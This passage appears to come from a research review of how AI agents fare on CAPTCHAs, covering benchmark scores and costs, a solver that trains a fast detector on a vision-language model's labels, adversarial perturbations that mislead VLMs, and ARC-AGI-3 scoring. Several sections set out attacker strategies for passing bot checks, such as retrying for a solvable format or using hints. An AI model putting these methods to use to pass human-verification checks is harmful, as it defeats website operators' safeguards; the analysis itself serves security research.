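Liu and colleagues published the generators, which fits the 2003 requirement that a CAPTCHA's code be public. They also published the test puzzles and answers. The formats were probably new to the models they tested, but later models may have trained on the published puzzles or on new ones made with the generators.

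### Scores, costs and time

The models ran in Browser Use, the harness from the original Open CaptchaWorld tests. Four of them attempted all 519 puzzles in the test set. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted only 135, because they were too slow and expensive for the full set. The success rate in the table is the average over the 27 formats, and the last column is each model's reported cost divided by the number of puzzles it solved.

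| Model | Attempted | Solved | Success rate | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 8 | 5.9% | $102 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 14 | 3.2% | $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 4 | 3.0% | $15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 6 | 1.3% | $8 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 519 | 6 | 1.3% | $4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 519 | 5 | 0.9% | $6 |

Liu and colleagues argue that these costs would ruin an attacker. That is plausible for GPT-5.2, but Gemini 3 Flash achieved more than half of GPT-5.2's success rate at less than 1/200 of the cost per solved puzzle. Paying people would probably still be cheaper. Human solving services charge 0.5 to 2 cents for existing puzzles. They might charge more for these, but their prices would have to rise more than twentyfold to match the cost of using Gemini 3 Flash.

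Time is a more serious obstacle for agents. Models with a high reasoning setting took between 16 and 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle, so a time limit of a few minutes would stop them even when they would have reached the correct answer. Part of the delay came from queues at the model providers. GPT-5.2 sometimes needed an hour for one step.

The 98.8% human score comes from participants with a computer science background, who had no time limit. They failed about three of 268 puzzles and took an average of 31 seconds per puzzle, near the upper end of what Searles and colleagues measured for image grids. The slowest format was 3D Viewpoint, where the visitor selects all the views that show the same wire frame with colored edges. It took participants two minutes.

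Eight people without a computing background solved 85.2% of the puzzles. The lowest scorer, aged between 80 and 90, solved 66.7%. If a site required two correct answers in a row, that person would get in less than half the time. Each animated puzzle also loads about 0.5 to 10 megabytes of images, which is a burden on a slow connection.

### More reasoning

Liu and colleagues also varied how much Gemini 3 Flash reasoned. It solved 0.6% of the puzzles with minimal reasoning, and 1.9%, 2.5% and 3.2% at the low, medium and high settings. At the high setting, it used an average of 18,500 reasoning tokens.

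The Next-Gen CAPTCHAs paper concludes that the benefit of reasoning quickly levels off, but its figures don't clearly show this. Going from low to medium reasoning effort added 0.6 points for 7,600 more tokens, and going from medium to high added 0.7 points for 5,600 more. Each gain is only three or four puzzles, too few to tell whether even longer reasoning would help. Nearly all the puzzles remained unsolved despite a large amount of reasoning.

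Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between Gemini 3 Flash's success on a format and the number of steps or reasoning tokens it used, although such correlations existed on older formats. They take this as a sign that the new formats are of a different kind. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 0% on 19 of the 27 formats, which leaves little variation in success to correlate with steps or tokens.

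### Eight puzzles out of 135

GPT-5.2 attempted a subset with five puzzles per format, so its score on any format can only be a multiple of 20%. It solved two Color Counting puzzles and one puzzle in each of six other formats, for a total of 8 out of 135, or 5.9%.

With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 11%. This is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For Claude Opus 4.5, which solved four puzzles, it runs from about 1% to 7%. The ranges overlap so much that the test doesn't establish which model is better.

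Results for individual formats are even less reliable. GPT-5.2 failed all five puzzles in each of 20 formats, but a model that can solve 45% of a format's puzzles will fail five in a row about one time in twenty.

Liu and colleagues want success rates close to zero because an agent needs to get in only once. If p is the chance of success on one try, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

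1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At its 5.9% solve rate, GPT-5.2 has a 52% chance of passing at least once in twelve tries. At the ends of the rate's confidence interval, the chance would be about 31% and 75%. Twelve tries would cost about $72, at the $6.02 per puzzle that Liu and colleagues report, and could take 3 to 15 hours. Blocking visitors after three failures would reduce the chance to 17%.

The calculation assumes that the site picks a format at random each time and that the attacker attempts every puzzle. An attacker who can skip puzzles may do much better by waiting for a format the model can solve. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro read the code for each format and write a short solving strategy, which they gave to Gemini 3 Flash. Flash's overall score rose from 3.2% to 6.4%. Almost all of the gain came from Red Dot, in which the visitor must click a set number of red dots as they appear. Flash's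 score on that format rose from 15% to 100%, while its average on the other 26 stayed at 2.8%.

Gemini 3 Flash could therefore see and click the dots, and it had failed because it didn't know the right procedure. If a site chose among the 27 formats at random and let visitors ask for a different puzzle, an attacker with this hint could keep asking until Red Dot appeared. It would appear at least once in twelve puzzles about 36% of the time. The site could drop the format, but only after finding out that a hint defeats it.

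### Formats chosen because a model failed them

The low scores also depend on how Liu and colleagues chose the formats. They designed a larger pool of candidates, made about 20 pilot puzzles for each, and tested Gemini 3 Flash on these puzzles. They kept a format only if the model solved fewer than 30% of its pilot puzzles and people solved more than 90% of a sample of ten.

This is selection against a model, which means keeping only the test items that a chosen reference model fails. Suppose a designer invents 100 formats, discards the 73 that a model can solve, and publishes the other 27. Every published score will be low, even though the model could solve most of the new formats. Liu and colleagues report how many formats they kept but not how many they tried, so their results show that it is possible to find 27 new formats that stop agents, but not how often a new format stops them.

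It makes sense for a website to select puzzles that agents fail. But as with ZeroBench, this selection guarantees little about how other models will perform, since they may have different weaknesses.

Two results suggest that selection explains only part of the low scores. The filter would have admitted formats that Gemini 3 Flash solved a quarter of the time, but the model scored at most 20% on every format in two full runs without hints. The filtering also did not use the other five models, and four of them did slightly worse than Gemini 3 Flash. They should have done clearly better if the formats exploited only peculiarities of that model. The formats were difficult for that whole generation of models, at least in this harness.

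The filter also biases the human score upward, because Liu and colleagues discarded formats that people found hard. Even so, participants without a computing background fell below the 90% threshold.

### Vision, action and the harness

Static Jigsaw shows how hard it is to find the cause of a failure. In one recorded attempt, the agent looked at the right part of the page but never dragged a piece, and pressed submit on its sixth step. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to agents choosing the wrong kind of action.

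The harness allowed dragging. Claude Opus 4.5 solved three of the five jigsaws in it, while the other five models solved none. A complete inability to drag can't explain their failures, although Claude may have been better at using this software. Gemini 3 Flash still failed all 20 jigsaws when given a hint about how to solve the format. It may have dragged the pieces imprecisely or misjudged where they belonged.

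A tester could separate these explanations by numbering the pieces and positions and letting the model answer in text, for example "piece 4 goes in the top left corner". A model that answers correctly but fails in the browser can solve the puzzle but has trouble moving the pieces. Without such a test, a low score on Static Jigsaw isn't evidence of poor vision.

The harness more likely explains the failures on the animated formats, because a single screenshot per step removes the motion. GPT-5.2 solved none of the 50 animated puzzles it attempted, compared with 8 of 85 (9.4%) in the other 17 formats. More than a third of the benchmark depends on information that the model barely receives, if at all. An attacker could supply that information by recording the page and comparing frames, as with SpookyBench.

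Liu and colleagues tested how much the harness matters by running Claude Opus 4.5 in three different ones. It solved none of the 135 puzzles in CrewAI, two (1.5%) in Browser Use and six (4.4%) in Claude Cowork. The difference between two and six could easily be chance, particularly since Claude solved four in Browser Use in the main test, but the gap between zero and six is harder to dismiss. Liu and colleagues conclude that better software does not close the gap, which is fair for these three harnesses. However, none of them was built to solve CAPTCHAs, and software designed for that purpose has solved earlier formats.

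### Spatial CAPTCHA

An earlier design, *Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025), tests spatial reasoning, which people use constantly and which researchers already knew models do badly. It did not filter out puzzles that a model could solve. Its 1,050 puzzles come in seven formats, which cover judging directions, imagining another viewpoint, rotating objects mentally, and following several changes in a row, such as folding a flat pattern into a cube.

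In Agent Sight, a program places boxes and cylinders in a three-dimensional scene and asks what one of the figures would see. The visitor chooses among four views. The wrong ones show the same scene from other positions, so the visitor can't find the right one just by recognizing the objects. The program discards scenes in which more than one answer could be right or the differences between views are too small to see.

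The difficulty of a puzzle depends on how people perform. Kharlamova and colleagues calculate it as

d = 0.6T + 0.4E,

where T and E rank the puzzle by how long people take and how often they fail. The formula contains no model results, so low scores can't come from selecting individual puzzles that a model failed.

The best of ten models, o4-mini, solved 31.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 29.0%. Six of the other models scored within three points of the 21.4% expected from random guessing. This supports the idea that spatial reasoning was a real weakness in 2025, although the models only gave answers and did not operate a web page.

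A program that guesses at random passes one Spatial CAPTCHA puzzle in five and has a 94% chance of passing at least once in twelve tries. A site that used Spatial CAPTCHA would therefore need to require several correct answers in a row. Most Next-Gen formats avoid this problem. In many of them, the visitor has to find every correct cell in a grid or type a hidden text, so random guesses almost never work.

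This makes human accuracy important, but the published figures are unclear. One table gives 89.5% and another 99.8%. Kharlamova and colleagues counted a puzzle as passed if at least two of three people chose the right answer within 30 seconds. If errors were independent and the puzzles equally hard, individual accuracy of about 80% would give an 89.5% pass rate. At that accuracy, only about half of visitors would solve three puzzles in a row, compared with 1% of programs that guess.

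Kharlamova and colleagues also compared their puzzles with 150 imitations of reCAPTCHA's image grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on the grids, solving 55.3% of them. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did worse on the grids, solving 4.0% of them and 24.0% of the spatial puzzles, probably because guessing helps with multiple-choice questions. Replacing image grids with these puzzles would therefore block strong models more often but weak models less often. Kharlamova and colleagues planned versions in which visitors move objects themselves, and *TuringSpace* (2026) has since introduced interactive spatial CAPTCHAs.

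### Later models on the same formats

About half a year after the Next-Gen formats appeared, a specialized model solved roughly half of the puzzles in a test of the non-animated formats. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) introduces two models for operating phones, computers and websites, and compares them with five general VLMs on several sets of CAPTCHAs. The team that developed the two models includes researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group.

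Each model received one screenshot per puzzle and had to reply with the complete list of clicks, drags or text entries. Any missing or extra action made the answer wrong. The Next-Gen test left out the ten animated formats. It also left out Red Dot and Static Jigsaw because their published answers contained errors. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, with 16 of the 20 older formats for comparison.

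| Model | Open CaptchaWorld, 16 formats | Next-Gen, 15 formats | Spatial CAPTCHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-2-27B | 56.3 | 54.5 | 48.6 |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 50.7 | 47.6 | 42.8 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 55.6 | 20.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.7 | 14.1 | 31.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.8 | 7.2 | 24.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.3 | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.4 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

The Next-Gen scores in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* may include two formats that the team meant to exclude. The report names 15 formats and gives a total of 319 puzzles, but those 15 have only 279 puzzles in the published set. All 17 formats without animation, which include those two, have 319.

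The general models solved far fewer Next-Gen puzzles than older puzzles under the same conditions, so the new formats were harder for them. They were also improving. GPT-5.2's only successes were in these 15 formats, where it had solved 8 of 75 puzzles (10.7%). Seed-2.0-Pro, a ByteDance model, solved 20.4%, though the harness was different and GPT-5.2's sample was small.

The two UI-Venus-2 models did almost as well on the Next-Gen formats as on the older ones. Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the smaller model, solved only 2.8%, so the smaller model's gain came from further training, not from its size or basic design. Training on similar puzzles, which anyone can produce with the public generators, would explain this result, but the formats would then no longer have been new to the model. If the training did not include such puzzles, general practice in operating screens was enough to solve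 about half of them.

Some of the low scores in the table are weak evidence of poor vision. On Spatial CAPTCHA, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-9B scored well below the 21.4% that a model would get by clicking on options at random, so many of their failures must come from how they gave their answers. In *HLL* (2026), an interactive test of ten other formats, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average success rate, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

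As of December 2026, no one has published results for newer models on the ten animated formats. GPT and Gemini models released after the original test have no published results on any of the 27 formats.

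## A solver that learns each new category as it meets it

The developers of the CaptchaArena model trained it on prepared puzzles before testing it. Salman and Bicakci studied a solver that gets its training examples from the puzzles it attempts while in use. If this works, an unfamiliar puzzle category protects a website only until the solver has attempted it a few times.

### A fast detector and a slower teacher

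The solver combines two models. The first, the detector, is the image classifier that Plesner and colleagues published. It is very fast, but it can only choose among 13 classes. The second is an open VLM with seven billion parameters, which is slower but accepts any category.

The detector processes each picture first. If its confidence is low, or if the puzzle involves a category that is not on the detector's list, the VLM answers instead. The VLM's answers then become training labels for the detector, so nobody has to label pictures by hand.

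Salman and Bicakci tested the two models, separately and together, on 893 pictures from 16 classes. For each picture, the solver had to name one class.

| Solver | Accuracy over all pictures | Average over the 16 classes | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 75.5% | 60.0% | 4 ms |
| VLM alone | 80.5% | 81.0% | 225 ms |
| Both together | 85.4% | 84.2% | 71 ms |

The combination does best because the two models make different mistakes. The detector recognized 90.5% of crosswalks but only 68.9% of motorcycles, while the VLM recognized 41.9% of crosswalks and 93.2% of motorcycles. The average over classes is less reliable than the overall figure because the test set had only two pictures of mountains. Misclassifying one of them changes that average by about three points, as much as the combination's lead over the VLM.

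On Google's live demonstration page, the combined solver got 181 of 206 puzzles right at the first attempt (87.9%) and passed all 100 sessions. It can do this while labeling only 85.4% of pictures correctly because it just has to decide whether each picture shows the target. When the target is a bus, for example, mistaking a bridge for a chimney does no harm. If every label had to be correct, the solver would get a nine-picture puzzle right only about 24% of the time. The live test used the same models as the test on saved pictures, so it shows how well they work together, not whether the solver improves with use.

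### New categories after one or two puzzles

The detector's list did not include taxis, tractors or boats. Salman and Bicakci added each to a separate copy of the detector by training it on a few pictures that the VLM had labelled and the same number of pictures from each old class. A nine-photograph puzzle usually contains three to five pictures of the target, so five training pictures correspond to about one puzzle and ten to about two. The table shows the share of new pictures that the detector then recognized, averaged over ten runs.

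| Training pictures | Taxis | Tractors | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 70% | 28% |
| 5 | 86% | 74% | 48% |
| 10 | 96% | 84% | too few pictures |

These figures come from only 28 pictures of taxis, 20 of tractors and 11 of boats, and each run tested the detector on just five of them. Salman and Bicakci attribute the differences to how much the pictures vary. Nearly all the taxis were yellow cars on streets, while the boats ranged from rowboats to yachts.

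Learning a new class also made the detector worse at the old ones. Its accuracy on them fell from 83.1% to about 76% after training on five pictures of taxis or tractors, and to 66% after five pictures of boats. With 23 pictures of taxis, the loss shrank to 3.3 points. Because a fresh copy of the detector learned each new class, the experiment doesn't show whether such losses add up when one detector learns many classes in a row.

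The solver could handle the new classes even before the detector learned them, because the VLM already recognized every tractor and boat and 82% of the taxis. Training the detector made labeling faster, since the VLM takes about two seconds to label nine pictures and the detector takes about 0.04 seconds. An attacker who wants to pass one puzzle would barely notice the difference, but one who runs many solvers could process about 50 times as many pictures on the same hardware, though the VLM remained the better choice for boats.

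### From new classes to new formats

Salman and Bicakci describe their method as general. They note that Halligan solved puzzles in 26 formats with a VLM, and conclude that the same kind of learning would work for any of those formats. Their experiments don't test this, because taxis, tractors and boats were new classes within one format.

The method may work less well on reCAPTCHA's other grid, the sixteen-square puzzle, where the VLM located objects less accurately than a mid-sized detector did. Salman and Bicakci left this grid out of the learning experiments because the VLM's labels would have made the detector worse. But the VLM found crosswalks, stairs and taxis, which the detectors for this grid could not, so its labels might still have helped with those categories.

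The method makes the VLM's existing abilities faster and cheaper to use, but it can't teach the detector anything the VLM can't do. A website's response could help sort good labels from bad, since an accepted answer is probably correct. But correct examples would be scarce on a format like Chen and colleagues' slider, which Halligan rarely solved. Formats that require a drag or a rotation would also need a different kind of fast model, because a classifier can't produce those actions.

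Training on prepared examples avoids the need for a capable teacher. For *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) collected more than 180,000 training examples for 20 formats, or about 9,000 per format. Two of the formats are text questions and the rest are visual. They trained a separate small add-on to the same VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for each format. The table compares the model before and after training on some of the visual formats, and includes human results for reference. A puzzle counts as solved if either of two attempts was correct.

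| Format | Before training | After training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted word | 2.0% | 98.5% | 88.5% |
| Clicking letters in order | 34.0% | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| Nine-picture grid | 66.0% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Sliding a piece into place | 10.0% | 36.5% | 98.0% |
| Arithmetic selection | 1.0% | 2.5% | 95.5% |
| Jigsaw with swapped pieces | 1.0% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

With a single attempt, the trained add-ons averaged 64% over all 20 formats, compared with 86% for people, though the add-ons beat people on seven formats. GPT-4o solved 92% of the distorted-word puzzles without special training, so the low score on that format before training did not reflect a hard visual problem.

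On the jigsaw, by contrast, thousands of examples made almost no difference, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved only about 1%. Unfamiliarity therefore can't be the main reason the trained model fails. But that model was small and received pictures of only 224 by 224 pixels, so a larger model with sharper pictures might learn more from the same examples.

More attempts hardly helped either. The trained model solved 36.5% of the slider puzzles within two attempts and still 36.5% within five, which suggests that it kept making the same mistakes.

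### Solving the grids without any training

For familiar image grids, an attacker may not need a detector that learns. The two free models that Sivakorn and Gottlieb used accept any word as a target, so a new object class needs no extra training. The first compares each photograph with the phrase "a photo of" followed by the target, and with "a photo of something else", and solved 58% of 662 nine-photograph puzzles. The second looks for the target in the whole picture and solved 43.5% of 338 sixteen-square puzzles.

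Each model takes about a second or less per puzzle, even on a laptop. Labelled puzzles served only to choose between models and adjust a few settings. A larger model would probably not have helped much, since the largest of the first model's three versions has seven times as many parameters as the smallest but solved only six percentage points more of the puzzles.

Despite these modest scores, the solver passed 92.6% of live sessions because it could attempt up to 20 puzzles in each. Successful sessions took a median of three puzzles and 57 seconds. Sivakorn and Gottlieb add that Google seems to accept some answers they would mark wrong, such as selecting the rider along with the motorcycle.

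Claude Sonnet 5 was more accurate, but it cost an average of $0.15 per nine-photograph puzzle and $0.27 per sixteen-square puzzle. Because it failed some puzzles, each correct answer cost about $0.16 and $0.53 respectively, far more than human solving services charge. The small models cost almost nothing to run, so an attacker has little reason to pay for a more accurate one.

An attacker therefore needs at most about ten pictures to teach a solver a new object class, while a new format can require thousands of examples and the trained model can still fail on it. None of these studies measured how many days a new class or format delays an attacker.

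### How an adversarial perturbation works

A website can also alter its pictures instead of choosing new ones. Suppose a classifier f receives a picture x whose correct class is y. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and it is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. Training changes the classifier to make the loss small. An adversarial perturbation leaves the classifier alone and changes the picture to make the loss as large as possible:

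maximize L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here δ is the complete set of changes, and δᵢ is the change to one color value of one pixel. The bound ε limits the size of each change. Salman and Bicakci set it to 4/255, so no color value could change by more than 4 on the scale of 0 to 255.

A program finds the perturbation gradually. For each color value, it calculates whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss, and moves the value one step in that direction. It repeats this ten times and cuts back any change that exceeds the bound.

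Such small changes can have a large effect because they all push the classifier's score in the same direction. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. Suppose raising any one of them by one step changes the classifier's score for "bus" by 0.0001, upward for some values and downward for others. If every value moves four steps in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by about 60. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by less than 0.2.

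The same example shows why a perturbation may not work on another model. If the second model's score depends on different color values, the changes no longer all move the score in one direction and act much like random noise.

Salman and Bicakci observed that the perturbation lowered the detector's accuracy from 83% to 0%, while the VLM's accuracy on the same pictures fell only from 78.7% to 75.0%.

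### A simulated year of attacks

Because the VLM could still read the altered pictures, it could label them for the detector. After training on about 1,800 of them, or 200 puzzles' worth, the detector was right on 57% of pictures with the original perturbation. Training on about 10,800 pictures raised this to 65%, compared with 71% when all the labels were correct. The extra training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83% to 73%.

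A real website would respond with a new perturbation, so Salman and Bicakci simulated 12 monthly rounds. In each round, the website computes a perturbation against its own copy of the detector, and the solver then retrains on the altered pictures. The website has access to the original detector, its training data and the training method, but not to the labels the VLM assigns. In half of the simulations, it also lacks the order of the solver's training pictures. The table gives the detector's average accuracy on the altered pictures over the year.

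| Training labels | Website knows the order | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | yes | 28.4% | 60.1% |
| All correct | no | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| From the VLM | yes | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| From the VLM | no | 58.9% | 62.3% |

The VLM labelled only about 70% of the altered training pictures correctly, yet the detectors trained on its labels resisted new perturbations best. Its mistakes made the solver's detector differ from the website's copy, so perturbations computed for the copy worked less well on the solver's detector.

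The attacks did lasting damage to the detector, although Salman and Bicakci call each one a temporary setback. Its accuracy recovered only to between 60% and 64%, about 20 points below its original accuracy on unaltered pictures. The attacks did much less damage to the solver as a whole, which could still send every picture to the VLM. The perturbations would then mainly slow it down.

These results depend on which model the website attacks. Salman and Bicakci assume that it targets a public detector and doesn't know that the solver also has a VLM. They never computed a perturbation against the VLM itself, although its parameters are public and a website that guessed the model could do so. The VLM withstood an attack on a different model, which is weak evidence of how it would perform under a direct attack.

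### Perturbations that transfer to VLMs

Two studies from late 2026 show that perturbations can also mislead commercial VLMs whose parameters are secret. Both compute the perturbation against several open vision encoders at once, because a change that misleads all of them is more likely to mislead an unknown model. They aim to make the VLM describe a specific different picture, for example a rusty piece of metal where a person sees a duck.

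In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used 100 pairs of pictures to test how the success of such attacks depends on the bound ε. To find the regions that matter most to the target model, their method also asks it 121 questions about partly covered versions of each picture.

| Bound ε | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
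| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The attack usually fails at 4/255, the bound that Salman and Bicakci used, so the VLM in their experiment may have held up partly because the perturbation was so small. But the figures at this bound probably understate the risk of ordinary errors, because making a model describe a chosen picture is harder than making it give any wrong answer.

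The success rates at 16/255 include descriptions that match the chosen picture only loosely. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy required a closer match, the rates fell to 69% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini and 31% for Claude.

*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applied the closer match to newer models, without querying them while computing the perturbations. With perturbations bounded at 16/255, the attack succeeded on 36.8% of pictures for GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% for Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. On pictures from a different collection, the rates were 17.3%, 36.1% and 49.6%. A simpler version of the attack succeeded on 69.0% of pictures for six open models at 16/255, but on only 25.4% at 8/255.

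Shahgir and colleagues mention CAPTCHAs as a possible use for the attack. A website could alter the buses in a grid of nine pictures to resemble other objects, and the other pictures to resemble buses, so that any successful alteration would make the solver's answer wrong. If the attack worked independently on each picture, all nine would fail to fool GPT-6.1 Sol only 1.6% of the time at the 36.8% rate, and 18% of the time at the 17.3% rate. These estimates are rough because neither study used CAPTCHAs, and a model that describes a picture wrongly might still answer correctly when asked whether it contains a bus.

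The perturbation must also leave the puzzle easy for people. A 16-step change is four times as large as the one Salman and Bicakci used, and it can show up as a faint texture on smooth areas such as the sky. A website would have to test whether this bothers visitors, particularly those with poor eyesight.

A perturbation that misleads the VLM would also interfere with the solver's learning, because the detector would train on labels that the website had influenced. The attacker could switch to a VLM that the perturbation affects less. Shahgir and colleagues' results suggest that switching would help, since the same method worked about twice as often on Claude Opus 5.5 as on GPT-6.1 Sol.

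## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

Salman and Bicakci's solver had to retrain its detector for every new object class. A general model may not need more training if it can learn a rule while it works, by trying things and remembering the results. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with small puzzle games that come without instructions or a stated goal. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run tests of this kind, launched it on 25 March 2026. The leading models then scored below 1%, but in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

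In the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, the player saw a few pairs of colored grids and had to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to find the rule by acting. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Apart from the list of available actions, a model receives little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

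### One game, level by level

One of the public games is called ka59. All the games have four-character codes as names because a descriptive name could give away the goal. The first of ka59's seven levels shows two characters and two outlined targets. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed this level in 37 actions, although it wrongly believed that clicking teleported the active character.

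Level 2 requires the player to push things and match shapes. Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never got further. The later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced, as in all ARC-AGI-3 games.

Ten people also tried ka59. Seven completed level 1, five completed levels 2 through 5, four completed level 6, and three finished the game. Most of those who failed therefore got stuck on the first two levels, before they had worked out the rules.

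Opus had a similar problem in another game, ar25. In level 1, movements are mirrored, and Opus recognized this by its fourth action. In level 2, the mirror's axis can also move. Opus discovered this at action 227, but then invented rules about punching holes.

The models often mistook a new game for one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout, when the task was to combine keys. Models made a similar error when they miscounted legs in VLMBias, but a player has many chances to notice the mistake during a game.

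### Keeping the games new

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, describes games that the foundation's designers made by hand, trying to avoid similarities with existing ones. The games use no letters, numbers, recognizable objects or conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on basic ideas such as solid objects, simple geometry, gravity and things that pursue goals.

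The designers also compared the games with each other, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game needed a 400-line solution but a program of 400 lines or fewer could solve both, the games would be too similar because the second added almost nothing new.

ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 secret, in two sets of 55. The private games mostly use different rules from the public ones, so a model can't prepare for them just by memorizing the public games.

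The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, whose developers receive the games during the test. ARC Prize requires the developers to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some games could still leak over time. The fully private set is for a Kaggle competition, where programs run without internet access.

Outsiders can see results for individual games only in the public set, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* points out. For the private games, they have only ARC Prize's overall scores.

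The designers also required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with exceptions for some opening levels. Unlike Liu and colleagues with the Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, they describe no rule for discarding games that a particular model could solve. Early tests with AI influenced the design, but selection against one model probably doesn't explain the low scores at launch.

### What "humans score 100%" means

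ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco. Each person saw a game only once and had about 20 minutes for it, with a hard limit of 30. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. According to the technical report, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, 135 of which made it into the benchmark.

About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted the game if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% human score in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) refers to this rule, so it means that some people can finish each game, though a typical person may not.

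ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished a public game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games under the official scoring rules.

The GreaterWrong commenter momom2 argues that ARC Prize chose its measures to guarantee high human scores and low AI scores. This is a fair criticism of the headline comparison, but the scoring rules didn't create the gap. Comparing an average person with a model at launch would still have given roughly 48% against less than 1%.

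### Counting actions

The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it takes. Only actions that affect the game count, so longer reasoning between moves does not lower the score.

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions. The baseline h is the number that the median person needed, or the slower of the two middle people if the number of people is even. A model that completes the level in a actions scores

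S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops official runs at five times the baseline, where the score would be 4%. The technical report's formula also squares the cap, which would allow 132%, but the report's text and ARC Prize's scoring guide both give a maximum of 115%.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has n levels and a model completes the first k, its score for the game is

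E = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ).

The second term is the weighted average, with uncompleted levels scored as zero. The first term prevents very efficient play on some levels from making up for uncompleted ones. For example, a model that completes four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

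Opus 4.7's score on ka59 shows how the formulas work. It scored 2.04% on the game and completed only level 1. That level has a weight of 1 out of a total of 28 for the seven levels, so its score on the level was 28 × 2.04%, or about 57%. It used 37 actions, which implies a baseline of about 28 actions, since (28/37)² is about 57%. Matching the baseline would have raised its score for the whole game to only 3.6%.

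ARC Prize changed the human baseline and the scoring cap on 14 April 2026. Until then, the baseline for each level was the second-best person's result, and a model could score at most 100% per level. But in at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option allowed the shortest solution, so a lucky person could set a baseline that others could not reach by playing well. Because of the cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level also scored below 100% overall, even if they beat it on every other level.

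Suppose seven people completed a level in 20, 22, 25, 28, 35, 40 and 60 actions. The old baseline would be 22 and the new one 28. A model that needed 37 actions would score 35% under the old rule and 57% under the new one. Overall, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, a small difference for a person but a large one for a model that scores below 1%.

### From below 1% to 100%

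ARC Prize's launch announcement gave frontier AI's score as 0.26%. According to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*, this was GPT-5.4's score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%. In the technical report, published after the scoring change, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first with 0.50%. A model that matched the human baseline on level 1 of a six-level game and completed no others would score 4.8%, so these models were failing most of the opening levels or wasting many actions on them.

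The table shows how scores rose after that. The last column gives the best score that ARC Prize lists for models with results in more than one harness. Most of the figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, but the score for Opus 4.8 is from Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the standard-harness scores from October onward are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

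| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Best score in any harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
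| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

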